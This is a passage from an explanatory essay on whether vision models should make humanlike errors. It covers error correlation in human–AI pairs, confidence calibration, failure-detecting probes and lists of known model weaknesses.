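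Shared errors also help with prediction less than the argument implies. People can foresee a shared error only if they know they would make it themselves. Someone who is sure that a blurred dog is a bear will expect the model to identify the image correctly and won't notice the mistake when it answers "bear".

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much it helps to combine answers from people or CNNs that make different errors on pictures with phase noise. In their study, 145 people classified 4,800 noisy pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five CNNs classified the same pictures after varying amounts of training on the noise. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

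The mixed pairs often did best. The correlation between a person's and a network's underlying scores for the labels was around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. In the researchers' theory, when two observers are equally good, combining them multiplies the strength of the evidence by

√(2 / (1 + ρ)),

where ρ is that correlation. With the values they used for their predictions, the gain is 23% for a person and a network (ρ = 0.33), 11% for two people (0.62) and 8% for two networks (0.71).

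The advantage of pairing a person with a network disappears if one is much less accurate than the other. Steyvers and colleagues found that these mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy. By their formula, if a person is right 80% of the time, a network must be right roughly 63% of the time to be a better partner than a second person.

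Confidence also affects the accuracy of mixed pairs. Under the heaviest noise, they were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only their answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both partners' confidence and corrected for each one's typical errors.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and point out that this conflicts with the aim of imitating human vision. In their study a computer combined the answers, but in practice a person usually has to decide whether to take the advice, and could lose the benefit by following the AI when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. However, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that people make more use of AI advice when it complements their own expertise, though they don't always trust the adviser more.

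### Confidence, abstention and lists of weaknesses

If a model can signal when it is likely to be wrong, people don't have to infer its failures from their own. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. Calibration alone isn't enough for deciding which answers to accept. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

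A system that abstains when unsure must rank its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) warns that when this ranking fails at high confidence, errors go undetected. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) found such errors in a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. On the half of image pairs where the model was most confident, it failed on 12.2%. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect these failures. Given one failure and one success from that half, the probe ranked the failure as riskier 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the model's own confidence. The model's activity evidently held information about its failures that its confidence did not reflect.

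Developers can also map a model's failures directly. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small network predicted which questions chat-type VLMs would get wrong. Given one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the network rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures of multimodal models by cause. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, such as misjudging whether an object would fit. Users could learn a short list of such weaknesses even if people don't share them.

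*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) supports this idea with algorithms unrelated to vision. People predicted an algorithm's behavior well when its rule was compact, came readily to mind and closely matched what the algorithm did. Ranking posts by number of likes meets those conditions, though it isn't humanlike.

These methods have trouble with untested situations, which are the subject of the argument's first step. Probes and lists of weaknesses come from failures already collected, and confidence can mislead on unfamiliar images, as when the 2018 networks grew more certain under some of the heavier distortions. But humanlikeness has the same limitation. Researchers establish it on particular images, and Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed between mild and severe distortions. A model that shares people's errors on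 blurred images may not share them on images with an unfamiliar kind of fog.

### Which uses need humanlike errors

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A person hands over a task and doesn't check each answer | Failures that the person can foresee, through humanlike errors or a short list of known weaknesses |
| A system handles clear cases and refers the rest to a person | Confidence that ranks right answers above wrong ones |
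| A person and a system both judge every case | Similar accuracy, independent errors and informative confidence |
| Scientists use a model to explain human vision | Humanlike errors |

The fourth step is therefore too strong. Humanlike errors are essential only for the scientific use. For handing over tasks, they are one of two ways to make failures predictable. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) also warns that closer alignment could make a model's output harder to tell from a person's, and that developers have to choose which people a model should resemble.

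One product may need some parts to make humanlike errors and others to make different ones. A driver who lets a car steer itself has to know in advance which roads and weather it can't handle, and humanlike failures would make that easier. The same car's emergency brake is most valuable when it detects a pedestrian the driver has missed.
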